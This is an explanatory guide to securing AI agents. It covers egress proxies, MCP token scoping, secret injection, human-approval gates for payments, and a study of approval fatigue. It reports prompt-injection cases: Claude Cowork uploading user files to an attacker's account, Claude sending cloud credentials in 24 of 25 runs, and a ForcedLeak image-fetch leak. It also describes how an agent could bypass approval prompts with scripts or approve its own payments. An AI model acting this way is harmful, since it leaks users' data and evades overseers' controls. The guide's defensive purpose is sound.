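### An outgoing request, step by step

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that receives each outgoing connection and decides whether to forward it. It works only if the server has no other route to the network. On Linux, Claude Code's shell sandbox gives a command a private network with no connection to the real one, and on macOS it blocks connections that do not go to the proxy. According to Anthropic, most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so they fail to connect even to an approved address. The same restriction prevents malicious code from bypassing the proxy by ignoring the settings.

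When the bug-report server submits a report, the proxy compares the destination's hostname and port with an allowlist, which here contains only the tracker. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numeric address. It should check that address too, because a domain's owner can point the domain at a machine inside the company. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, including the one from which cloud machines collect their own credentials. It still allows an approved name to resolve to a private office address, because companies need this for internal sites.

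Looking up a domain name can itself leak data, because a program can put a secret in the name it looks up. NVIDIA therefore recommends allowing lookups only through designated, trusted DNS servers.

Next, the proxy checks which program is making the request. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, checks the calling program, host and port against its rules. If the attacker starts a separate script inside the sandbox, the script can't use the server's route to the tracker. The check does not help against a malicious library, because the library runs as part of the approved program. A proxy can also check which account the request uses at the destination.

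The proxy has to read the request to check the operation. Traffic to the tracker is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read little more than the hostname. A proxy that terminates TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, decrypts the request, inspects it and encrypts it again. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that the server accepts it. The proxy can then allow the server to create a report in one project but refuse a request to delete a report.

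OpenShell supports such rules, and NVIDIA suggests on its promotional page allowing requests that fetch data while blocking those that upload it. This reduces leaks but does not stop them all. In the ForcedLeak incident, for example, a request to fetch an image carried the data out.

Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. It relies on the hostname the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use an approved name to reach a different site. Decryption makes this harder, but the proxy then handles every password and document passing through it in unencrypted form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

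Finally, the proxy records its decision. OpenShell logs the destination, port, program and reason for each connection it refuses. Operators should also log permitted requests, because an attacker may send data out through one of them.

The allowlist should start empty. For example, the containers OpenAI hosts for running agents' code have no outgoing network access by default. To enable it, an administrator must set up an allowlist for the organisation, and the developer must specify a network policy when requesting the container.

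### Data that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork had an allowlist of this kind, but its users' files were still at risk. Willison (2026) reported on 14 January, in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, that the security company PromptArmor had found a way to get data out through Anthropic's API, the web service that programs use to access its models. The API's address was on the allowlist because Cowork needs the service to function.

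In PromptArmor's demonstration, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy let the request through because its address was on the list of allowed addresses, and did not check whose account the request used.

The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* adds that the attack needed no approval from the user. PromptArmor first demonstrated it on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but it also worked on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier reported the same weakness in Anthropic's chat product, which Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed.

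Anthropic fixed the flaw in Cowork with a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests with the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. However, an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine could probably bypass a proxy inside it.

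Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function that a program can reach there. It had previously thought of the entries as places that Claude could contact, but allowing its own API also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The issue tracker has the same weakness if anyone can open an account on it. A compromised bug-report server could post the company's logs to the attacker's project, and a proxy that checks only addresses would allow it. The operator would need a rule that accepts only the company's account and, ideally, only one project. Anthropic could write such a rule fairly easily because it issues the tokens for its own service. An operator who depends on ten outside services may need ten different rules, and may find it hard to work out which functions of a large site such as GitHub could be used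 to send data out.

### When the harmful instruction comes from the user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attack could come through an employee. The researcher sent the employee an ordinary-looking request for help with a ready-made prompt, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials from the employee's computer to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

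The 25 runs used a single prompt, so 96% is not a general success rate for such attacks. Anthropic reports that single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The attacks differ, and Anthropic does not name the model in its internal test, so the gap between the figures is only suggestive. But Anthropic's explanation for the attack's success is plausible. Its model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the harmful instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

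Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation. An egress control blocks the upload no matter who requested it, and a limit on file access keeps the credentials out of reach. Anthropic bases this conclusion on how the limits work and does not report repeating the test with them in place. The reasoning is sound, provided that the user cannot waive the limits.

Claude Code's shell sandbox does not meet that condition by default. It lets commands read almost every file, and in an ordinary interactive session it may ask the user for permission when a command contacts a new domain. An employee who already believed the request was genuine might well agree. Anthropic describes two settings that together meet the condition for shell commands. `strictAllowlist` refuses unlisted domains without asking, and the other setting blocks access to credential files that the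 operator lists.

### Tokens that do little and expire soon

Someone who steals a credential can use it from another computer, where the operator's proxy has no effect. The damage then depends on what the credential permits and how long it remains valid.

MCP's login system uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives an access token that works like a temporary key. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the system optional and applies it to servers that communicate over HTTP. A local server that uses standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

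Suppose the issue tracker offers a remote MCP server. When the agent application sends a request without a token, the server refuses it and names the permission, or scope, the application needs, such as `issues:read`. After the user logs in and approves, an authorization server issues a token with that scope. If the agent later tries to create a report, the server refuses again and names `issues:write`, and the application can ask the user to approve a token that includes it. The user does not have to grant write access until a task requires it.

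Two details of the protocol can make tokens broader than this. If the server names no scope in its first refusal, the application requests every scope that the server publishes. Under the protocol, the published list should contain only the minimum scopes, but Model Context Protocol lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. When an application needs more access, it also requests its earlier scopes again to keep them. A token's permissions therefore tend to grow as the agent works, so a token stolen later tends to give the thief more access.

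Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens. If a token expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour, unless they also steal the refresh token, which the application uses to obtain new access tokens. For applications that cannot securely store a secret of their own, such as programs on users' computers, the authorization server must replace refresh tokens regularly.

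Each token should also work at only one server. The application names the intended server when it requests the token, and an MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server. If the tracker's operator turned dishonest, it could misuse the token at the tracker but could not use it to read the user's mail on another server. This protection works only if the authorization server supports tying tokens to a specific server.

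The protocol also bans token passthrough, in which a server forwards the token it received to another service. If the tracker's server needs customer records from a database, it must get a separate token for that database. With passthrough, the database's log could show the wrong source for a request, and a caller might avoid the tracker's limits by calling the database directly. A token stolen from one service could also work at the other.

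A dishonest server can ignore the ban, so protection depends on the receiving service refusing the token. The July 2026 version of the protocol places a similar restriction on the credentials an application uses to identify itself. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, these credentials stay tied to the authorization server that issued them.

### What open-source servers use instead

Many servers use none of these protections. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that some services people want to connect do not support OAuth, so the server prompts the user for an API key. Such a key typically works until someone replaces it.

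*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports a survey by Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. Astrix downloaded the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model work out what credentials each server used. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on API keys or other long-lived tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Among API keys, 79% reached the server through environment variables.

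The model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4% of servers. Even if all of them used OAuth, long-lived secrets would still be more common, at 53% to about 35%. That ranking might be wrong if the model often misread the files, and Skverer does not report a manual check.

The sample is probably also smaller than the 5,200 servers in the headline. Skverer found that about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. He estimates that the sample covers 19% of some 20,000 servers, or about 3,800. Astrix favoured popular repositories and published the survey in October 2025, so the shares may differ for obscure servers and may have changed since.

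Under the protocol, local servers are meant to take credentials from their environment, so the figure for environment variables is less damning than it appears. A key that never expires and gives access to the whole account is a greater problem, wherever the user stores it.

Astrix offers a free program, MCP Secret Wrapper, that fetches the key from a secure store when the server starts and puts it in an environment variable. This keeps the key out of configuration files, which users may accidentally publish. But the running server still holds the key, and a compromised library inside it can read the variable. Skverer also acknowledges that the wrapper does not reduce a key's permissions or make it expire sooner.

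### Keeping the credential outside the server

With secret injection, a proxy adds the credential to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the server never holds the credential. NVIDIA recommends this method for agents but does not list it as a mandatory control.

Claude Code can hide real tokens from the shell commands it runs in its sandbox. A command sends a placeholder in its request, and a proxy replaces it with the token if the destination is a permitted host. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this, and Anthropic still labels the decryption feature experimental. If the user lists no hosts for a token, the proxy supplies it to every domain on the general allowlist, so it is safer to list hosts for each token. Local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so they would need a separate proxy.

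The bug-report server could work the same way. It would send each report with a placeholder, which the proxy would replace with the user's token for the tracker. A compromised library that searched the server's memory would find only the placeholder.

The library could still misuse the account by sending its own requests through the proxy. Injection prevents theft of the credential, so the misuse ends when the operator stops the server or closes its route. Until then, injection does not restrict what the server does. The Claude Code feature would not have stopped the Cowork attack either, because the attacker supplied a different key, and replacing placeholders does not filter out other credentials in the request.

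Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent in Anthropic's cloud, keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox and checks each request before using it. According to Anthropic, when the agent sends code to GitHub, the Git program in the sandbox authenticates to a proxy with a limited-scope credential. The proxy verifies this credential and checks details of the request, such as whether the code is going to the permitted branch, before it attaches the real token and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the sandbox therefore cannot steal the GitHub token or use it to change another branch.

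The credential should also stay out of the model's context, where a prompt injection could lead the model to reveal it. In the agent software OpenClaw, the agent can request a secret by name, and the user types the value into a masked field that writes it directly to a store. According to OpenClaw, the value never appears in the conversation. The software also provides a proxy that adds secrets to outgoing requests.

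### Data held by a remote server

These limits on files and connections apply only within the operator's own systems. If the company replaces its local bug-report server with a remote one, the agent application sends the report to someone else's machine. The remote service can then store the text, share it or have it stolen in a break-in. The egress proxy can't detect any of this, because it handles only the original request, which is permitted and goes to an approved address.

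The most reliable protection is sending less data. A bug report may need the error message and the software version, but not the customer's name or the passwords that sometimes end up in logs. The application should use ordinary code to remove these details before it sends the request. Telling the model to leave them out is less reliable, because it may overlook something or follow a hostile instruction instead.

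Scopes limit what the service can collect by itself through the user's account. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that connectors inherit the user's full permissions and recommends making them read-only by default. Read-only access prevents a connector from deleting records or posting messages as the user, but a dishonest operator can still copy everything the connector can read. Restricting access to a single project or folder is more useful for confidential data, if the service offers such a scope.

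The value of a scope also depends on who runs the server. Google already holds the mail that its Gmail server provides, so a narrowly scoped token limits the agent and anyone who steals the token, but not Google. If another company runs the mail server, the scope determines how much of the mailbox that company can see.

Revoking a token ends the service's access to the account. This is easier when each server has its own narrow token. Model Context Protocol points out that revoking a single broad token disrupts every workflow that uses it, which gives an operator a reason to hesitate. Cowork gives each session a separate token that an administrator can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

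Revoking a token does not retrieve data the service has already received. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a revoked token may work until it expires. This is another reason to keep tokens short-lived. After a suspected breach, the operator should revoke the token first, then use the log of permitted requests to work out what data the service may still hold.

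## Building a pause for human approval into a workflow

An agent with narrow credentials and egress limits can still take serious actions that those limits permit. Suppose a company's agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox and pays them by calling `send_payment` on a payments server, using a token that can pay from one account. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the request still goes to an approved server with a valid token, so neither limit stops it. The company wants a person to approve each payment before it goes out.

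### Three ways to make an agent ask

The easiest way to add a pause is to include a sentence such as "check with the user before every payment" in the model's instructions. The model will usually comply, but it may fail to follow the instruction during a long task, act as if the user has already agreed, or follow a hidden instruction in an invoice to pay at once. The agent application then receives an ordinary tool call and carries it out without approval.

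NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of security tests on several agents. The most common defence the testers met was instructions to avoid risky behaviour, and they routinely got past it. NVIDIA concludes that controls have to work outside the model. It makes a sandbox for agents, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the argument holds without the tests because an instruction is just more text in the model's context, and the model may act against it.

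The second way is for ordinary code in the agent application to check each proposed call and show the user a dialog for certain tools, whether or not the model requested approval. This works for every call that passes through the code, but the model may be able to get the same result another way. If the payment token is in an environment variable and the agent can run shell commands, the model can write a script that contacts the payment provider directly. The application registers only a shell command, perhaps of a kind the user has already allowed, so it never shows the payment dialog.

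The third way is to put a gate outside the model, where the gate holds the token or controls the only route to the payments server. The agent's script can still contact the provider, but the provider rejects the request because the script has no token.

| Arrangement | The model calls the tool without asking | The model uses a script instead of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The payment goes out | The payment goes out |
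| Prompt in the application | The application pauses | The payment goes out |
| Gate that holds the token | The gate pauses | The provider rejects the script |

Only the gate is enforced in both cases. An application's own prompt can also serve as a gate, but only if the application keeps the token away from the model and everything the model can run.

Some vendors sell approval gateways that sit between the application and its servers. *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes one from TrueFoundry that holds matching `tools/call` requests and notifies an approver. A similar product from hoop.dev shows the approver the command, its target and who requested it, then releases the request or returns an error to the agent. Both descriptions come from the products' own vendors. Either gateway can control only the traffic that passes through it, so the operator should try to make a test payment that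 bypasses the gateway and confirm that it fails.

### Whether MCP requires approval

Under the 2026-07-28 version of the Model Context Protocol, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop with the ability to deny" a tool call. In technical standards, a capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason; a requirement would use MUST. An application that never asks its user about a call can therefore still comply with the protocol.

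The other advice on approval is also optional. Model Context Protocol recommends that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's arguments before sending them, and log tool use for audits. Each developer decides how the interaction works, so a company that needs approvals has to build or buy a system for them.

### The gate, step by step

The pseudocode below handles one proposed call. The lines after `#` are comments.

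```
on_proposed_call(call):
    rule = match(call)            # deny first, then ask, then allow
    if rule is DENY:
        log(call); return refusal to the model
    if rule is ALLOW:
        return execute(call, new_key()) and log it
    # an ASK rule matched, or no rule did
    request = freeze(call, approvers, expiry, new_key())
    save(request, workflow_state)
    show(request) to the approvers
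    halt

on_decision(request, answer, person):
    if person is not an authenticated approver:
        log(person); return       # the request stays open
    if answer is not APPROVE, or request has expired,
       or anything in it has changed:
        close(request); log(request); resume with a refusal
    else if claim(request):       # can succeed only once
        result = execute(request.call, request.key)
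        log(request, person, result); resume with result

on_expiry(request):
    close(request); log(request); resume with a refusal
```

The gate intercepts the call and looks for a matching rule. It checks deny rules first so that a broad permission cannot override a specific ban. If no rule matches, it pauses the call for human approval, because otherwise a tool newly added to the server could run before anyone had considered it.

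A gateway may be able to read some arguments from the HTTP headers, along with the tool's name, because the July 2026 protocol lets a server's developer mark arguments for the application to copy there. A payments server could expose the amount this way, in whole cents because the protocol accepts only integers here, not decimals. The gate still has to read the full message before requesting approval, since the developer may have marked only some of the arguments.

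Saving the workflow's state lets the program stop while it waits for approval. The approver may be in a meeting, and the machine may restart before they answer, so the saved request belongs in a database rather than in the program's memory.

The gate should build the approval screen from the frozen call, not from the model's summary, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction might describe a payment to an attacker as a routine refund. For a payment, the screen should show the recipient, account number, amount and invoice number. If it also includes the model's explanation, it should label that text as the model's.

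Authenticating the decision means checking that it came from someone entitled to make it. Emailing an approval link is a poor method for the invoice agent, which can read a company mailbox and might open the link itself. The approver should log in somewhere the agent has no access to. The agent should also have no access to any web address that accepts decisions from other programs, because it could use that address to approve its own payment.

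Just before executing a request, the gate checks that it still matches what the approver saw. The gate then marks the request as used, in a single database operation that succeeds only if the request is still open. If the approver double-clicks, or two managers approve at once, only one attempt succeeds. The log should record refusals and expired requests as well as payments, since a run of refused payments to the same account may be the first sign of an attack.

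If nobody answers an approval request before it expires, the workflow must treat the request as refused. Otherwise, an attacker could get a payment approved just by submitting it when nobody was at work. Cloudflare, which offers a service for running long workflows, gives an example that waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense. That may suit an expense claim, but a payment needs a shorter limit because a supplier's bank details can change within a week. An unnecessary refusal does little harm, since the agent can submit a new request. Whatever the product, the operator should let a test request expire and check that no money moves.

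### What an approval has to cover

An approval should permit one specific action. If the gate records only that the manager approved a payment, someone could use that approval for a different payment. The table lists the details the gate must link to each approval, with invented example values.

| Item | Value in the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Server and version | The payments server, with the hash of the reviewed package | A changed server uses an approval meant for the old one |
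| Tool | `send_payment` | The approval permits another tool, such as one that adds a payee |
| Exact arguments | Harlow Print, account ending 4417, $1,200, invoice HP-208 | The amount or account changes after approval |
| Approver | The finance manager's login | Anyone who can reach the gate can answer |
| Expiry | Four hours after the request | Someone uses an old approval when the facts have changed |
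| Single use | Request 5817, not yet used | One approval pays the same bill repeatedly |

The company cannot pin a remote server to a version, so the gate can record the server's address and the approved copy of the tool description instead.

To detect changes, the gate hashes these items in a fixed order. If the saved request passes through other programs, the gate also needs a secret key to produce a code that nobody else can forge, because someone who altered the amount could calculate a new ordinary hash to match.

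Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for calls that a server cannot finish without more input. The server gives the application saved state, which the application returns when it repeats the call. If the state affects what the caller may do, the server must protect it against alteration and reject it if the integrity check fails. The protocol also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry and a hash of the important arguments in the state.

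These measures don't make the saved state single-use, because a copy of a valid approval still has a valid signature. Model Context Protocol therefore requires a server to enforce single use itself where that matters. The payment gate does this with its record of claimed requests.

### A payment that changes after approval

At 10:02 the agent proposes paying Harlow Print $1,200 for invoice HP-208. The gate saves the call, and the finance manager approves it at 10:40. Meanwhile, a second version of the invoice has arrived in the mailbox with a total of $12,000. When the workflow resumes, the model reads the newer version and submits a payment with the approval for request 5817 attached:

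```
approved:   Harlow Print, account 4417, 1200.00 USD, HP-208
submitted:  Harlow Print, account 4417, 12000.00 USD, HP-208
```

The two hashes differ, so the gate refuses the payment before anything reaches the payments server. The gate doesn't need to determine whether the new amount is an attack, a typing error or a legitimate correction. If the company owes $12,000, the agent can submit a new request, and the manager will see the new amount.

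Sometimes a small change is normal, as with a payment in a foreign currency. The original request should then include a limit, such as "up to $1,230", so that the approver agrees to the range. If the gate instead allowed differences of a few per cent without telling the approver, part of the payment could go through without human approval.

In a simpler design, the gate executes its own saved copy and ignores anything the model submits later. The $12,000 payment then cannot go out, but the $1,200 payment might still be wrong if Harlow Print has withdrawn the first invoice. LangChain advises developers to look up outside facts such as prices, stock and policies again after a long pause. The payment gate should check that the invoice is still open and that the supplier's bank details have not changed. Something could still change between this check and the payment, but the risk is much smaller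 than over an approval period of several hours.

The gate can check only what it sends. A malicious payments server could receive the correct details and pay a different account, much as the Postmark server added a recipient to messages that looked correct. The company can reduce this risk by having the gate contact the payment provider directly instead of through the tool server.

### How a retry can pay twice

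A correctly approved payment can still go out twice. Suppose the gate sends the $1,200 payment and the provider makes it, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The gate then has no record that the payment succeeded. If it tries again, the provider receives what looks like a new request and sends another $1,200.

Claiming the approval does not solve this problem, because after a crash the gate's record cannot show whether the provider has paid. If the gate marks the request as used before sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid. If it marks the request afterwards, a crash between them can lead to a second payment.

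The solution is a unique key for each payment, called an idempotency key. The gate creates the key once, saves it with the request, and sends it with every attempt. The provider stores the key with the outcome. If the same key arrives again, the provider returns the first outcome without moving more money. The gate must reuse the key when it retries, because the provider would treat a request with a new key as a separate payment.

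MCP does not provide such a key. Its messages have identification numbers, but MCP requires a new number when an application repeats a call with extra input. The payments tool therefore needs an argument for the key, and the server has to pass the key to the provider. TinyFish, an AI company, quotes US National Security Agency guidance that safe repetition "is not directly enforced by MCP". TinyFish points out that this matters more in the July 2026 version, where an application resumes a paused call by sending it again.

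If a service does not accept unique keys, the gate can search it for a payment with the same invoice number before trying again. If the search is inconclusive, the gate should stop and alert a person, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate one.

### How LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Claude Code pause

LangGraph is LangChain's framework for building agent workflows out of steps called nodes. A developer pauses a workflow by calling `interrupt()` inside a node. A component called a checkpointer then saves the workflow's state under an identifier, and LangGraph waits until the application resumes the workflow with an answer.

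On resumption, LangGraph restarts the whole node. It does not continue from the line that paused, so anything before `interrupt()` runs again. This can defeat the approval in a carelessly written node:

```
def pay_invoice(state):
    reserve_budget(state["invoice"])      # runs twice
    call = ask_model(state["invoice"])    # may give a new amount
    if interrupt(call):                   # pauses the first time
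        send_payment(call)
```

On the first run, the node reserves the budget, the model proposes $1,200, and the node pauses. After the manager approves, the node restarts from the beginning, so it reserves the budget and asks the model for the payment details again. `interrupt()` now returns the manager's answer at once, and the node pays whatever amount the model has just produced, even if it isn't $1,200. To prevent this, an earlier node should prepare the call and its unique key, so that the rerun reads the saved values. The budget reservation should also be in a separate node or come after the approval.

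Two other mistakes can weaken the pause. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, a signal that interrupts normal execution. If the developer wraps the pause call in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception and the workflow doesn't pause. LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within a node, so if the code skips the first question when it reruns, the answer to that question could go to the second.

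LangGraph waits indefinitely, so the developer has to add an expiry. The application also has to authenticate the approver, because LangGraph accepts any answer the application passes in and checks its format only if the developer has defined one. For approvals that another system controls, LangChain recommends an arrangement that fits the payment gate well. The workflow should treat the resumption only as a sign that the operator has returned, look up the decision in the other system, and start a new approval there if the request has changed.

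OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* covers a similar feature in the JavaScript version of its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. A developer marks a tool with `needsApproval`, either always or under a condition such as an amount above $500. When the model calls the tool, the SDK pauses the run before the tool executes and returns a list of pending approvals. The application approves or rejects each one and passes the saved state back, and the run continues from where it paused. A rejection can include a message for the model, such as the reason for refusing.

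The application can store the state in a database indefinitely. The state contains the pending calls and the decisions, so anyone who can edit it may be able to change an amount or turn a refusal into an approval. The state should therefore have the same protection against alteration that MCP requires for a server's saved state. It may also contain the application's own data, and OpenAI warns developers not to put secrets there. In case the agent's code changes while a request is waiting, OpenAI recommends storing a version number and resuming with the matching code. For payments, it may be simpler to cancel the waiting requests at each code update and ask for approval again.

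The `alwaysApprove` option approves a tool for the rest of the run, even if the application saves the run and resumes it later. If the finance manager used it for the $1,200 payment, the agent could pay $12,000 in the same run without another pause. The option is reasonable for looking up invoices, but a payment tool should not offer it. For some kinds of tool, the kit also lets code answer the approval request in place of the person. OpenAI's Python version has a setting that turns approval off completely for hosted MCP servers the developer trusts.

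Claude Code uses permission rules. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Anthropic says these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and that written instructions to the model do not change them. According to Anthropic, a deny rule for an entire tool also removes the tool from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against `rm` (the command that deletes files), blocks only the matching commands and leaves the shell tool available.

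Developers can also write hooks that check calls before the rules do. A hook can refuse a call, but Anthropic does not let a hook's approval bypass the deny and ask rules, so a faulty hook cannot cancel an organisation's bans. Like any application prompt, the rules can miss a harmful action. A rule against `rm` would not match a script that deletes the same files by other means, so that case needs a sandbox.

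| | What starts the pause | What runs after approval | What a lasting approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The developer's code calls `interrupt()` | The whole node, from its beginning | Whatever the developer's code allows |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The tool's approval condition | The pending call | The same tool for the rest of the run |
| Claude Code | A matching ask rule | The pending call | Every call that matches an allow rule |

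All three pause inside the agent application, so none can reliably block unapproved payments on its own. The company still has to keep the payment token where the agent can't reach it. For a developer who needs to pause one tool, OpenAI's design is less error-prone than LangGraph's because it doesn't rerun earlier code. LangGraph can pause at any point in a workflow, which is more useful when a person has to correct a document or choose between plans.

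### Why a server cannot approve its own calls

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* describes how a tool server can ask the user a question while it handles a call. The server replies to the call with a message and a short form, the application displays them, and the user can accept, decline or close the form. A payments server could use this to ask, "Pay $1,200 to Harlow Print?"

The server controls this apparent approval, since it writes the question, receives the answer and decides what to do next. A malicious server could ask for approval to pay $1,200 and then pay $12,000, or pay without asking. The application has already sent the call by the time the question appears, so the server has everything it needs to act. The protocol also forbids servers from sending such questions to applications that do not support them, and Vercel, a web hosting company, notes that support varies among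 current applications.

A question from a trustworthy server is still useful as a second check. The server may have information that the gate lacks, such as a record that the company paid the same invoice last week. The application must show which server sent the question, so that the user does not mistake it for one from the application.

The protocol's other method sends the user to a web page. Servers must use it for passwords, API keys and payment credentials, which they may not request through a form. "Accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the application does not learn directly what happened there. The page can be part of an enforced approval step if the payment provider runs it and refuses to make the payment until the user confirms there. The tool server cannot get around this approval because the provider enforces it.

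A server can also label its tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four labels for behaviour, all of which are optional:

| Label | What it claims | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

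An application can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval, for example by skipping the prompt for read-only tools. But Model Context Protocol notes that "an untrusted server can lie", so a server could label a tool read-only and delete files with it. The protocol therefore makes its rule against trusting labels from untrusted servers mandatory (a MUST).

During the original discussion, one of MCP's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked how an application could use a label that it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. As a middle course, an application can safely let any server's labels add a pause, but only a trusted server's labels should remove one. A false claim that a tool is destructive leads only to an unnecessary prompt, while a false claim that it is harmless leaves the user with no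 prompt at all.

Even an accurate label describes only one tool, so the operator's own rules have to cover dangerous combinations of tools. For the payment agent, the operator should write an ask rule for `send_payment`, whatever label the server gives it.

### Where to put the pauses

A workflow that pauses at every step soon produces more requests than anyone will read carefully, so the operator has to choose which actions should require a pause. Five questions help with that choice. The examples come from the invoice agent.

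| Question | Pause before | No pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to undo? | Deleting a supplier's records | Saving a draft |
| Does it affect other people? | Telling a supplier that the company disputes a bill | Adding a private note |
| Does it spend or commit money? | Sending a payment or accepting a contract | Looking up a balance |
| Does it create new privileges? | Adding a payee or giving someone access to the account | Using a permission within its limits |
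| Does data leave the organisation? | Sending invoices to an outside accountant | Copying them within the accounts system |

One "yes" is usually enough to justify a pause. Privileges are easy to overlook because granting one may cost nothing and be simple to reverse. But once an attacker's account is on the list of payees, a later payment to it looks routine. The workflow should pause for approval when someone adds the payee, and again for the payment.

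For payments, the company might set a threshold, such as letting the agent pay known suppliers up to $100 without approval. An agent following an attacker's instructions could split a $900 payment into nine payments of $100, so the rule also needs a daily limit for each supplier and for the whole account. The gate has to track the totals, because the model may miscount.

An approval gate can decide whether data may leave based on what the agent has already read. Model Context Protocol mentions rules that block tools that contact outside systems once a session has accessed private data. A milder rule would let the invoice agent email suppliers freely at the start of a session, but require approval after it has opened both the payroll file and a message from a stranger. The gate needs a record of earlier calls to do this, and it should treat any tool it does not recognise as posing the highest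 risk.

The pause should come after the agent has worked out all the details and before the first step that is hard to undo. If it comes too early, the approver sees a plan such as "pay this week's invoices" with no amounts. One approval can cover a batch of payments if the screen lists every one and the gate ties the approval to the full list.

Actions that break out of a sandbox need a stricter rule. NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time an agent attempts an action the isolation rules would otherwise block, and says approvals "should never be cached or persisted". Suppose a developer lets an agent edit the terminal startup file `~/.zshrc` to add a harmless shortcut. If the application remembers that approval and applies it to later edits, an attacker who later gains influence over the agent can add a malicious command to the same file without another prompt.

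This rule conflicts with features such as `alwaysApprove`, which exist because people tire of answering the same question. NVIDIA's approach limits the number of prompts by making violations rare. The agent can read and write freely in its own workspace, except for configuration files, and the operator allows specific outside actions that the work regularly requires. The user approves or rejects other actions case by case, but NVIDIA would have the organisation block access to its most sensitive files with no option for a user to approve it.

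## How well people judge approval requests

Enforced approval prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects the harmful requests, which arrive among many harmless ones. People who review many requests in a row tend to pay less attention to each, which researchers call approval fatigue.

People had trouble judging permission requests before AI agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which Android users paid limited attention to these requests and often misunderstood them. Other studies found that people looked less closely at security warnings the more often they saw them. Agents make these problems worse because they can ask for approval dozens of times an hour, often for commands that are hard to read.

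### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They answered Claude Code's permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

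Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also tested Claude Code's permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

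| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier caught alone.

Testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed, which is where a second check would have helped most. They refused 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some harmful commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognize.

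### How far the result applies

The sample is large enough that the true refusal rate for similar testers under the same conditions is probably between 12% and 16%. Developers at work could refuse more or less often than the 13.6% measured here. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, and a real attacker would try to make the command less obvious.

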